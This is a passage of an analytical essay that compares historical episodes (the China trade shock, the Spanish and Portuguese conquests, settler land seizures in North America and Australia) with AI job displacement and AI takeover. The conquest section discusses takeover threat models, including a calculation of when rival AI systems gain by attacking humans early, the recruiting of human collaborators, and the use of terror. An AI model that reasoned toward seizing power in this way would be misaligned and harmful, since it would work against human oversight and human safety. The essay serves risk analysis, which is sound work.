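Press reports often make the shock sound larger than it does in the research. *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg 2026), an article in *Fortune*, attributes 59.3% of manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019 to China and gives a figure of "about 4 million jobs". The percentage comes from the 2021 paper, which measures the fall in manufacturing workers as a share of the working-age population, rather than the number of jobs lost. That share fell by 2.68 percentage points, and the paper attributes 1.59 of those points to Chinese imports. Part of the fall comes from population growth, which lowers the share even if nobody loses a job. The paper's estimate from census data is 50.9%, and its headline figure is 55%.

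In a working-age population of about 190 million, 1.59 percentage points is roughly 3 million jobs. The figure of 4 million is close to the net decline in American manufacturing employment from all causes over those years, so it probably isn't the number of jobs lost to Chinese import competition.

The 2013 paper is also more cautious because it attributes only 48% of the variation in import growth to changes in China, such as better factories, and the rest to demand. Imports explained 55% of the decline in the share of the population working in manufacturing in 2000–07, or about 2 million jobs, if all the import growth is counted, but 26%, or 982,000 jobs, if only the part due to changes in China is counted. The 2021 paper's percentages don't include this adjustment. Applying the same 48% would cut its 59.3% to about 28%, but that is only a rough guide because the later paper covers different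 years and measures imports differently.

| Jobs lost | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 982,000 | 2000–07 | Manufacturing jobs lost to changes in China |
| 1.53 million | 1990–2007 | The same, over a longer period |
| 1.5 to 2 million | 2000–07 | Manufacturing jobs, in the 2025 essay |
| Up to 2.4 million | 1999–2011 | Jobs of all kinds, including at suppliers and local businesses |
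| About 3 million | 2001–19 | The 59.3% estimate converted into jobs |

The figure of 2.4 million jobs, 985,000 of them in manufacturing, comes from later research summarised by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade.

All these totals also assume that Chinese imports had no effect common to every zone, which the method can't test. In the furniture example, the estimates imply that manufacturing employment falls by about 1.2 percentage points in the first zone and 0.1 in the second, but the data show only the gap of 1.1 points. If cheap Chinese parts had also added half a point to manufacturing employment in every zone, the gap would be the same but the national loss would be much smaller. Bertrand cites a study suggesting that the jobs gained from cheaper parts outweighed those lost to competition. She also notes that manufacturing's share of American jobs had been falling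 in a nearly straight line since the 1960s, with no obvious break when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

There is strong evidence that towns exposed to Chinese import competition did much worse than others, but the number of manufacturing jobs lost nationally could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than a million to several million.

### Applying it to AI

The simplest reason to use this research as a guide to AI comes from Autor and his co-authors, who write that "presumably, job loss is equally scarring" whether imports or technology caused it (quoted in Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*, 2021). They found similar lasting falls in employment in coal-mining areas after 1980 and in the places that the 2007–09 recession hit hardest. So the damage does not seem to require competition from China or from foreign factories.

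Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, accepts the parallel and finds it encouraging. According to Rogelberg, he points out that American unemployment stayed low after 2001 and that manufacturing output, adjusted for inflation, was 50% higher by 2024. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. But many workers in the exposed towns stopped looking for work, so they were not counted as unemployed, and output could grow without them. Slok's figures are good evidence that the country as a whole got richer, but they show little about what happened to the people who lost their jobs.

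*AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, makes the most detailed case against the parallel. It compares the 5% of workers most exposed to Chinese imports, about 6 million people, with those most exposed to AI. Its measure of AI exposure comes from a 2024 paper in which human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judged which tasks could be done in half the time or less with AI. Under the broadest definition, which counts jobs where AI could speed up at least half the tasks this much, 27% of workers are exposed. Under the narrowest, which requires at least 90% of the tasks, under 1% are.

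Workers exposed to AI earn more than those exposed to Chinese imports did, and most have a degree, while most of the earlier group had no education beyond high school. EIG thinks this will protect them, because better-paid workers lost little in the China shock. Over sixteen years, low-paid workers in the exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their original earnings, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

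But that protection may not last. Well-paid manufacturing workers did well because they could move to other firms and industries that still wanted their skills. Graduates, like Horton's delivery driver, are safe from AI only if they have other jobs to move to.

EIG considers a faster and larger shock, in which most of the 27% lose their jobs. It thinks this unlikely because AI needs data centres, which take time to build, and because central banks could respond to a national slump by cutting interest rates. If it did happen, EIG says, comparisons with Chinese import competition would be "pointless".

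### Office work has no Hickory

The ten zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure. The ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average by EIG's measure, and the most exposed places are unusually well educated. Autor makes a similar point in an interview with Gardels, *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*. He says the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but nobody talks about a clerical shock because those jobs weren't concentrated in a place that people could watch decline.

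Job losses do less damage to each place when they are spread out. If a factory with 3,000 workers closes in a town with 10,000 jobs, the town loses 30% of its jobs and its shops lose much of their trade. If AI removes 30,000 jobs in a city with a million jobs, ten times as many people are out of work, but the city loses only 3% of its jobs and has many other employers. Some smaller places depend on one call centre or back office, and Hickory would be a reasonable comparison for them.

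Spreading the loss also has disadvantages. If AI affects every large city about equally, an accountant in Chicago gains nothing by moving to Dallas. The loss would also be hard to detect with the method that made the China shock famous, because that method only compares places with each other. If every place lost 3% of its jobs, it would find no effect.

Autor's other two differences are that AI takes over tasks within jobs rather than eliminating whole industries, as imports did, and that it cuts American firms' costs, whereas imports hurt those firms. Suppose it costs a furniture factory $90 to make a table that sells for $100. If Chinese competition pushes the price down to $70, the factory closes and everyone loses their job, including the accountants and the cleaners. If AI instead cuts an insurer's cost per policy from $90 to $70, the insurer may lay off its claims clerks, but it stays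 open and keeps the rest of its staff. It might also hire if lower prices bring in enough customers.

The distinction is real, but it will probably blur over time. Once most insurers have used AI to cut their prices to $80, an insurer whose costs are still $90 is in the same position as the furniture factory. A translation agency whose customers can use AI directly may have to compete with it from the start. Autor does not think the difference makes workers safe. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that AI will displace workers, but with "a very different texture".

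### Which mechanism would carry over?

The American towns suffered because people were slow to move away, local businesses lost customers, and workers had skills that other employers didn't want. These causes don't all apply equally to displacement by AI.

Workers' slowness to move will probably matter less for office workers displaced by AI than it did for manufacturing workers. Autor and colleagues suggest that manufacturing workers stayed because of family, money, cheaper housing, or because similar towns were in trouble too. Office workers will have the same ties, but they have less need to move if they live in a large city, and less to gain from moving if the job losses are national.

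Local demand should also fall less, unless AI displaces a large share of workers everywhere. The problem would then be national, and lower interest rates could help, as EIG argues. But lower rates would create many jobs only if people spent the extra money on things that still need human work, as Albrecht expects them to.

The loss of specific skills is the mechanism most likely to carry over to AI. A claims clerk whose work AI can do has the same problem with every insurer in the country. Changing occupations could mean starting again at the bottom, as Horton argued about accountants. The China research offers only indirect evidence on how badly this would affect well-paid professionals, because most of the well-paid workers it followed could still sell their skills elsewhere.

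## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s

Chinese import competition put people in North Hickory out of work, but it did not change who governed them. The Aztecs and the Incas lost control of their governments to Spanish expeditions that began with a few hundred men. Between 1510 and 1515 a Portuguese commander, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized three of the most valuable ports in the Indian Ocean. A 2024 book by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors, quoted in Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors*, likens the arrival of AI to that of the conquistadors, the Spanish soldiers who invaded the Americas.

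### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo set out the argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), while working at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He was answering a view he had heard from the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others. In his summary, the view was that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined, so an AI could do it only by starting with the resources of a country like China or by growing much faster than the rest of the world for a while.

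He replied with three conquerors: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. All three won control of large regions within a few years, he argues, even though:

1. they had a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power
2. their technology and their strategic and diplomatic skill were better than their opponents', but not much better
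3. they knew very little about the places they were invading
4. they fought among themselves.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI could take over in "mildly favorable circumstances" more easily than people sometimes think. He does not say this is likely, and he warns that three cases can't prove anything about AI.

Most of the comparison with AI depends on the second premise. Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He guesses that the Spaniards and Portuguese also had more experience of conquest. Spain had already taken the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for a century. An AI's intelligence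 might give it a similar advantage. He thinks an AI with better software for drones, cyberattacks and persuasion would not need miraculous new weapons.

He acknowledged that he had read only encyclopedia articles before writing the essay. Some of his details are wrong, and a few of the errors affect the argument.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés reached the Mexican mainland in early 1519 with about 500 soldiers, some sailors, a few cannons and 16 horses (Kokotajlo counts 13). The Aztec Empire had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake. Kokotajlo puts the city's population at over 200,000, though estimates vary widely.

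On the way inland, Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, an independent people whom the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered, and they then became his allies. The alliance began in September 1519, not in 1520 as Kokotajlo says, and thousands of Tlaxcalans marched with Cortés to Tenochtitlan that autumn. So he was already leading a mostly Indigenous army when he entered the city and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage.

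In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the fighting that followed. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards murdered him, but in Spanish accounts he was killed by stones thrown by his own people. The Spaniards fled the city by night with heavy losses.

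Cortés returned in May 1521. Kokotajlo puts his force at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies, with 16 cannons and 13 boats, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors with 400 boats. Cortés himself counted around 900 Spaniards. The Indigenous totals are much rougher, because they come largely from Spaniards who had reasons to exaggerate the enemy's numbers and play down their allies'.

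Cortés built 13 small armed galleys to control the lake around Tenochtitlan, and they mattered more than their number suggests. Philip Hoffman explains in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that attackers could reach the city only along narrow causeways, where archers in canoes could shoot at them and defenders could remove the bridges to trap them. Even with the galleys, the siege took three months.

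By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the attacking army in the final battle, and the two armies were roughly the same size. Cortés and his thousand men therefore led one side of a very large war rather than defeating an empire by themselves.

### Peru, 1532–1572

Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men by Kokotajlo's count and 167 by Hoffman's. His two earlier expeditions down that coast had failed. The Incas had just fought a civil war between two brothers, and the winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro at the town of Cajamarca. The Spaniards hid around the square, attacked Atahualpa's bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men and captured him.

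Kokotajlo says Pizarro killed the emperor's retinue with a volley of gunfire. Hoffman gives more credit to horsemen with swords and lances, who could scatter foot soldiers and cut them down. He also notes that over half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before, which supports Kokotajlo's point about experience.

Cajamarca is the best evidence for his argument, because Pizarro had no Indigenous allies there. Pizarro held Atahualpa hostage, extorted 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, and executed him in 1533. By then he was finding allies among nobles in the capital, Cuzco, who had supported Atahualpa's defeated brother and welcomed the Spaniards as help against Atahualpa's generals.

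The Spaniards ruled at first through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. He rebelled in 1536, destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco. Hoffman describes 190 conquistadors holding the city for a year against more than 100,000 Incas, and adds in a note that they had help from Indigenous allies. The Spaniards did not control the whole country until the last independent Inca state fell in 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa in an afternoon.

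### The Indian Ocean, 1510–1515

Portugal wanted to control the trade between Asia and Europe, and Albuquerque planned to seize the ports that trade depended on rather than conquer whole countries. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in early 1510, lost it within months and retook it in November. He captured Malacca, near present-day Singapore, in 1511 and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but his attack that year on Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea, failed.

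Albuquerque had 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies at Malacca, according to *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008). The city had more than 100,000 people, and Hoffman estimates that its defenders outnumbered the attackers nearly twenty to one. The defenders had plenty of guns, but contemporaries wrote that they were short of gunners and powder, and the city had wooden stockades instead of regular walls. After taking the city, Albuquerque built a fortress, which the Portuguese held until the Dutch captured it in 1641.

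| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at first, about 1,000 by 1521 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Advantage in weapons | Large | Large | Clear at sea, small on land |
| Epidemic | Smallpox from 1520 | Yes, but historians dispute which disease | None |
| Local allies | Tens of thousands | None at Cajamarca, many later | Hundreds at Malacca |
| Gains | An empire of several million people | A larger empire | Ports and some control of sea trade |

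None of the three cases combines a small military advantage with the conquest of a large territory. Kokotajlo's examples of large conquests are Mexico and Peru, and his example of a small advantage is the Indian Ocean. To show that a small advantage can be enough to win an empire, he would need a single case with both.

### How much better were their weapons?

Kokotajlo accepts that steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but points out that the technology wasn't "god-like", since armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder ran out. That is true, but an advantage can be very large without being god-like. Subrahmanyam and Parker call the fighting in Mexico and Peru "deeply unequal" because one side had never faced handguns or steel weapons. They write that in Asia, 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire, whose soldiers had both kinds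 of weapon.

The Portuguese had better warships at first. In 1502 a squadron of 18 ships met about 90 Indian vessels off the Malabar Coast. The Portuguese sailed past in a line, firing their heavy guns at the waterline and lighter ones at the masts and crews, then turned and made a second pass. The Indian guns were too small to damage the Portuguese hulls.

Portugal's military advantage soon narrowed. In 1508 a fleet from Egypt and Gujarat defeated the Portuguese off Chaul and killed the viceroy's son. The Portuguese won at Diu a year later, but only after the governor of Diu had abandoned his Egyptian allies. By 1513 Albuquerque was telling his king that the guns made in Goa were better than those made in Germany.

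J. C. Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, goes further, arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. In his article *Myths of military revolution*, he attributes their expansion to local allies and above all to deference towards stronger Asian and African states, which let them trade and build forts in return. He also stresses disease in the Americas. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a favourable review, notes that Europeans created large land empires in this period only in the Americas, while the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building their own.

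Sharman is persuasive about land warfare in Asia but probably understates the advantage at sea. Still, Portuguese control at sea had limits. Muslim merchants from Kerala, in south-west India, armed their ships and kept trading with the Red Sea in defiance of it.

Kokotajlo responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that if the conquerors had no real advantage in skill, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less. This follows only if nothing else made up for the lack of skill. If smallpox, local allies or Asian rulers' tolerance did, we could expect an AI to have the same success only if it had a comparable advantage.

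### Smallpox and the amendment

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, made the main objection soon after the essay appeared. He argued that Old World diseases had destroyed the American societies, and that Kokotajlo had mistaken the effects of an epidemic for the effects of strategy. In his view, the lesson for AI would be to worry about engineered pandemics.

Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage and won over the Tlaxcalans. He added that if the Aztec Empire had 5 million people, 500 men conquered a society 10,000 times their size. If disease had already killed 90% of the Aztecs, the men still conquered a society 1,000 times their size, which he considered almost as surprising.

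Barnett thought the arithmetic was misleading because a country that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength. Its chain of command collapses and nobody brings in the harvest, so a few hundred invaders might face hardly any organised resistance.

Both men used too high a death rate for the years of the conquest, because the 90% figure describes the fall in population over several generations. Hoffman argues that the conquest itself caused much of that fall. People fled the fighting, and the Spaniards forced survivors to work away from home and took many women into their own households, so Indigenous families had fewer children. During the war, enough Aztec warriors survived smallpox to defend the city for three months. Hoffman also doubts that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, although some epidemic had killed their previous ruler and helped start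 the civil war.

He adds that other peoples of Europe and Asia had the same immunity as the Spaniards, so disease can't explain why Spain conquered Mexico and the Ottomans didn't. That is a good answer to his question of why Europeans were the ones who conquered the world. But it doesn't show that Cortés would have won without smallpox, which is the question that matters for AI. The epidemic killed the new Aztec emperor a few months before the siege. It also killed leaders among Cortés's allies, and Cortés was able to replace them with men loyal to him.

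In 2020, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his thesis: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later removed it, saying he had read three long history books and that his original claims were correct. One of the books was William Prescott's account of Mexico and Peru from the 1840s, long before historians made much use of records in Indigenous languages. The caveat seems worth keeping, because in Mexico the Aztecs' enemies were ready to fight them before smallpox arrived, and in Peru the civil war had only just ended.

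During the debate, Kokotajlo defended even the weaker version by arguing that civil wars and unrest are common. That is fair, and it means an AI would not have to wait for a plague. But under the weaker version, the chance of a takeover depends on how divided people are when the AI attempts it, and a list of conquests can't show that.

### Whose war was it?

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall emphasises the thousands of Indigenous and Black people who fought alongside the conquistadors and vastly outnumbered them. Many Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

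Restall accepts that weapons mattered. But according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, he regards the claim that they explain everything as a modern form of the old belief in European superiority. He explains the conquests by a combination of five factors, beginning with epidemic disease. ICT, a news service that covers Indigenous peoples, reports that he attributes the Aztecs' defeat to disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel.

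The allies had their own reasons for fighting. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat an enemy who had cut them off from trade. A prince of Texcoco, the Aztecs' most important partner city, joined Cortés after losing a dispute over the throne. From their point of view, the allies were recruiting the Spaniards, which was reasonable because a few hundred foreigners with horses and steel could break an enemy line but seemed far too few to rule Mexico.

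Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels the way the Spaniards exploited everyone else's. The Spaniards probably ended up in charge partly because Spain could keep sending people across the Atlantic, while nobody in Mexico could reach Spain. Repeated epidemics also weakened the Spaniards' allies more than the Spaniards themselves. The Tlaxcalans did not foresee what would happen over the next fifty years.

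Cortés's expedition was tiny, but a powerful kingdom backed the Spanish presence in America, even when its officials were trying to arrest him. Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to represent such a kingdom may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. An AI acting alone would have no such kingdom, though it might not need one if it could copy itself onto more computers.

Kokotajlo says the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. The economist James Miller, who also wrote *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, says they gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. Both claims are partly true. The Tlaxcalans kept their own local government and some privileges that other Indigenous peoples lacked, but they became subjects of the Spanish king. Spain also had a practical reason to keep such promises because it depended on Indigenous labour, unlike many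 later settler colonies. An AI that no longer needed human workers would lack that reason.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo addresses the objection that he picked only successful conquests. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He also says he had not heard of Albuquerque until the morning he started writing. He predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third like them, looked for one and found it.

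The prediction counts for something, because it suggests that the first two conquests weren't flukes. But he was looking for another success. Someone looking for failures in the same period would have found them just as easily:

- In 1510 Khoikhoi herders near the Cape of Good Hope killed Francisco de Almeida, Albuquerque's predecessor in India, and about 60 of his men.
- In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about 110 men. Maya warriors killed roughly half of them, and he died of his wounds.
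- In 1521 and 1522 Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese away from the coast near Guangzhou.
- In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida with about 300 men. Four survived.
- In 1553 the Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. They stayed independent for another three centuries.

These failures show that a small force with European weapons often lost. They also suggest that such a force won when its opponent had an emperor it could capture and many subjects who resented him, as the Aztecs and Incas did. The Maya had dozens of separate governments, so the Spaniards had to fight them one at a time, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

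It is hard to say which of these the modern world resembles. No single ruler could surrender it, which should make it harder to seize all at once. But it has many rivalries, and a government losing a war might accept help from an AI for the same reasons the Tlaxcalans accepted it from Cortés.

### Rival conquerors

Miller draws a different lesson from the Spaniards' quarrels. He thinks the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, but had no realistic chance against a determined Spanish effort in the long run. That makes attacking so early with so few men look like a mistake, except that another Spaniard would have conquered Mexico first if Cortés had waited.

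Several competing AI systems could be in the same position. Suppose one of them has a 30% chance of defeating human resistance today and would have an 80% chance in a year. If a rival has a probability *q* of striking first during that year, waiting gives the system a 0.8 × (1 − *q*) chance of winning, so it does better by attacking now if *q* is above 62.5%. If human allies raised its present chance from 30% to 50%, that threshold would fall to 37.5%.

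This gives some support to two of Miller's claims. The first is that rivalry could lead an AI to attack before it was strong enough to be confident of winning, so people might defeat the first attempt. The second is that such an AI would have more use for human collaborators than one that could wait. Miller adds that an AI unsure of winning might use terror to make people submit, as Cortés did, while one that could win easily would not need to.

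The calculation assumes that losing to people would be no worse for an AI than losing to another AI. An AI would have more reason to wait if people would delete it when it failed, while a rival's victory would leave it running. Miller's argument also depends on the systems being closely matched, because an AI far ahead of the others could wait longer.

### What follows for AI

The conquests do show that a party can take control without having more power than everyone else combined, if it can get some of its opponents to fight the others and end up leading the winning coalition. This refutes at least the simplest form of the view that Kokotajlo set out to answer. In Kokotajlo's example of how this might happen with AI, two groups of people go to war, one side wins because it has AI advisers, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders. Lobo similarly expects some people to help AI take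 freedoms away from others because they would benefit, as some local rulers did when they helped colonizers.

These three victories don't establish how likely such an outcome is. They would be much stronger evidence if they came from ten attempts than from a hundred, and there is no agreed list of comparable expeditions. Even an accurate success rate would describe men with steel and horses, often helped by disease, among people who had never seen them before, and it might not apply to AI.

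That unfamiliarity may be the most important difference. Kokotajlo himself has suggested that if the Aztecs had been able to watch the Spaniards in Europe and the Caribbean for twenty years, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger expeditions after him. People build and test AI systems and can read about Cortés, so they have a better chance than Moctezuma had, provided they can recognise a dangerous system and agree to act against it. But the Aztecs' neighbours knew a lot about the Aztecs, and that did not help them judge the Spaniards.

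Kokotajlo thinks other researchers underestimate the danger. He has cited a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that power-seeking AI systems would go on to take over if they had already caused at least a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo considers this too low. The conquests are a good reason to reject an estimate close to zero, but they barely help in choosing between 40% and 80%.

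## Indigenous land in North America and Australia

Spain kept some of its promises to the Tlaxcalans partly because it depended on Indigenous workers. British settlers in North America and Australia mostly wanted land, which they could work themselves or with convicts or enslaved Africans, so they saw the people already living there mainly as an obstacle. This history is relevant to the worry that AI might one day want resources people use without needing people's work. It is also a test case for the more hopeful argument that AI systems would respect human property because they would need property law among themselves.

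### Land without its people

The historian Patrick Wolfe's 2006 essay, *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native*, is the best-known account of settler colonies. He argued that settlers followed a "logic of elimination" because they came to stay. This included killing, but also moving people away, dividing shared land into private lots, and taking children from their parents to raise them as whites. Each practice left fewer people with a claim to the land.

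Wolfe's evidence includes the way Americans defined race. Any known African ancestor made a person Black, and the children of enslaved women were slaves too, so slaveholders gained workers. Native Americans with white ancestors could lose recognition as Indians, which reduced the number of people with rights to land.

Some settlers did rely on Indigenous labor. In North America, colonists relied on Native hunters for furs and deerskins, and until the 1960s cattle stations in northern Australia employed Aboriginal stockmen, often for little more than rations. After a tribunal awarded the stockmen equal pay, many stations dismissed them and made their families leave.

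### One lawful buyer

In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), the legal historian Stuart Banner shows that English colonists in North America usually bought their land, because buying was cheaper than fighting while the colonists were few and Native nations could ally with France. As settlers grew more powerful, they kept buying land but changed the rules of sale. Banner sees some law and some force in nearly every transfer, with the share of force growing over time.

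The most important rule restricted who could buy Native land. The British Crown banned private purchases in 1763, and Congress did the same in 1790. Officials said the bans would protect Native owners from fraud, which was a real problem, but the bans also made the government the only lawful buyer.

The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). One side traced its title to speculators who had bought land from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in the 1770s, and the other had bought from the federal government. No Native nation was a party to the case. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the side that bought from the government. He held that "discovery" had given European nations, and later the United States, the ultimate title to the land. Native nations kept a right to live on it, which they could give up only to the government. Marshall called the doctrine extravagant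 but thought the courts could not question it, because so many Americans' titles depended on it.

In *Theft Is Property*, Nichols says Native nations were left with a "right only to sell". Suppose a nation's land is worth 50 cents an acre to it for hunting and farming, and settlers would pay $2. If settlers could bid against one another, the price would approach $2. If the government is the only buyer, it can offer 51 cents. If squatters then drive off the game, the land may be worth only 10 cents to the nation, and the government can offer 11. The government's own laws require it to keep squatters out, but it gains by failing to. In 1809, when it was charging settlers at least $2 an acre for public land, it bought about 3 million acres in the Treaty of Fort Wayne for a few cents an acre.

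### Removal

President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up more intensive farming so that they would need less land. He also wrote privately in 1803 that he would be glad to see their leading men run up debts at government trading posts, because they would sell land to pay.

The Cherokees did much of what Jefferson had asked. They ploughed, wove cloth and ran schools, and the richest owned enslaved people. By 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper in their own script. They also refused to sell any more land. Georgia responded by extending its laws over their territory, barring Cherokees from testifying against white people in court, and giving away their land by lottery.

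In 1830 Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land in the east. Cherokee leaders opposed removal in court and in Congress. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not make it comply. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without their government's authority, signed a treaty giving up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million. The principal chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved the treaty with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees west. A common estimate is that 4,000 died.

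### Allotment

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into plots for private farms, with 160 acres for the head of a family and less for other people, and open the "surplus" land to settlers. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it. Many of the law's supporters sincerely thought private property would help Native people prosper.

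The land held by Native nations and individuals fell by 65%, from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to figures that John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, gave Congress. About two-thirds of the lost land was "surplus". Individual owners lost most of the rest through sales, debts, unpaid taxes and fraud.

Treaties did not prevent Native nations from losing land. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowas and Comanches would give up more land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. Congress opened their reservation to settlers without enough valid signatures, and a Kiowa leader, Lone Wolf, sued. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation by passing a law.

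Congress ended allotment in 1934, and Native nations have since won back some land and powers. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that Congress had never abolished the reservation it promised the Creeks after forcing them west in the 1830s. Much of eastern Oklahoma is therefore still Native territory under criminal law, though a later ruling restored some of the state's power there.

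### Australia without treaties

Britain made no treaty when it founded a convict colony at Sydney in 1788. Its officials believed that the inhabitants were few and did not farm, and so did not own the land under English law. Banner argues that colonists soon learned otherwise. By then the Crown had granted land to many settlers, and admitting that Aboriginal people had owned it would have cast doubt on the settlers' titles.

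In 1835 John Batman claimed to have bought about 600,000 acres around what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal leaders. The governor declared the purchase void on the grounds that the land already belonged to the Crown. Lawyers later called the idea behind his decision *terra nullius*, or land belonging to no one.

Aboriginal people fought the settlers and later organised strikes, petitions and lawsuits. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen walked off the Wave Hill cattle station and demanded their land, and in 1975 the government handed part of it back.

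Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people, from islands in the Torres Strait, sued the state of Queensland in 1982. Their families had owned and inherited marked garden plots for generations. In 1985 the state parliament tried to end the case by passing a law declaring that any such rights had disappeared when Queensland annexed the islands in 1879. The High Court struck that law down because it conflicted with a national ban on racial discrimination. In 1992 the court rejected *terra nullius* and ruled that Indigenous land rights, which it called native title, had survived British settlement. It also ruled that valid grants of private land had extinguished native title, so homeowners kept their land.

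### The argument from property law

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among future AI to having to retire in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care less about their neighbours' values than about whether the neighbours respect their property. Hanson thinks people could live well among far more capable machines if the machines applied the same law to people as to each other.

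Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. Without these rights, they argue, people and an AI with different goals would each do best by attacking first. In their model, a side gets 5,000 points for attacking an unsuspecting opponent. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does, so attacking scores higher whatever the other side does. With enforceable contracts, the two sides can trade, and each gains 3 points per exchange. After 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001 points, more than it could get by attacking.

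The result depends on both sides expecting trade to last. If trade has a 0.1% chance of ending permanently after each exchange, each side can expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 points, which is less than it would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if the chance of trade ending after each exchange is above 0.06%, attacking yields more points no matter how many exchanges are possible.

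Colonists in the American South had made good money trading with Native nations for deerskins. By about 1800 deer were scarce and the cotton gin had made the land much more valuable, so there was less to gain from trade and more to gain from taking the land.

Salib and Goldstein recognise a similar limit. They argue that people could keep a comparative advantage over AI, but only if employing them did not use up whatever the AI was short of. Suppose supporting a person takes 20 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, and an AI could do the person's work with 5. An AI short of energy would lose by hiring the person. They write that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". If the AI had plenty of energy but was short of chips, hiring the person would free chips for other work. American settlers were more like the AI short of energy, because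 they were short of land, which Native people also needed to live.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that human property could be safe even if human labour were worthless. He points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take roughly $1 trillion of property from Alaskans. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would then seem safe. By the same reasoning, AIs that robbed people would have to worry about being robbed themselves.

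### Why settlers did not fear being next

American settlers needed property law among themselves, and they kept their own titles secure while taking Native land across most of a continent. A Georgian who won Cherokee land in the state's land lottery had little reason to think the state would later take his farm. *Johnson v. M'Intosh* had put Native land in a separate legal category, so taking it did not set a precedent for taking anyone else's.

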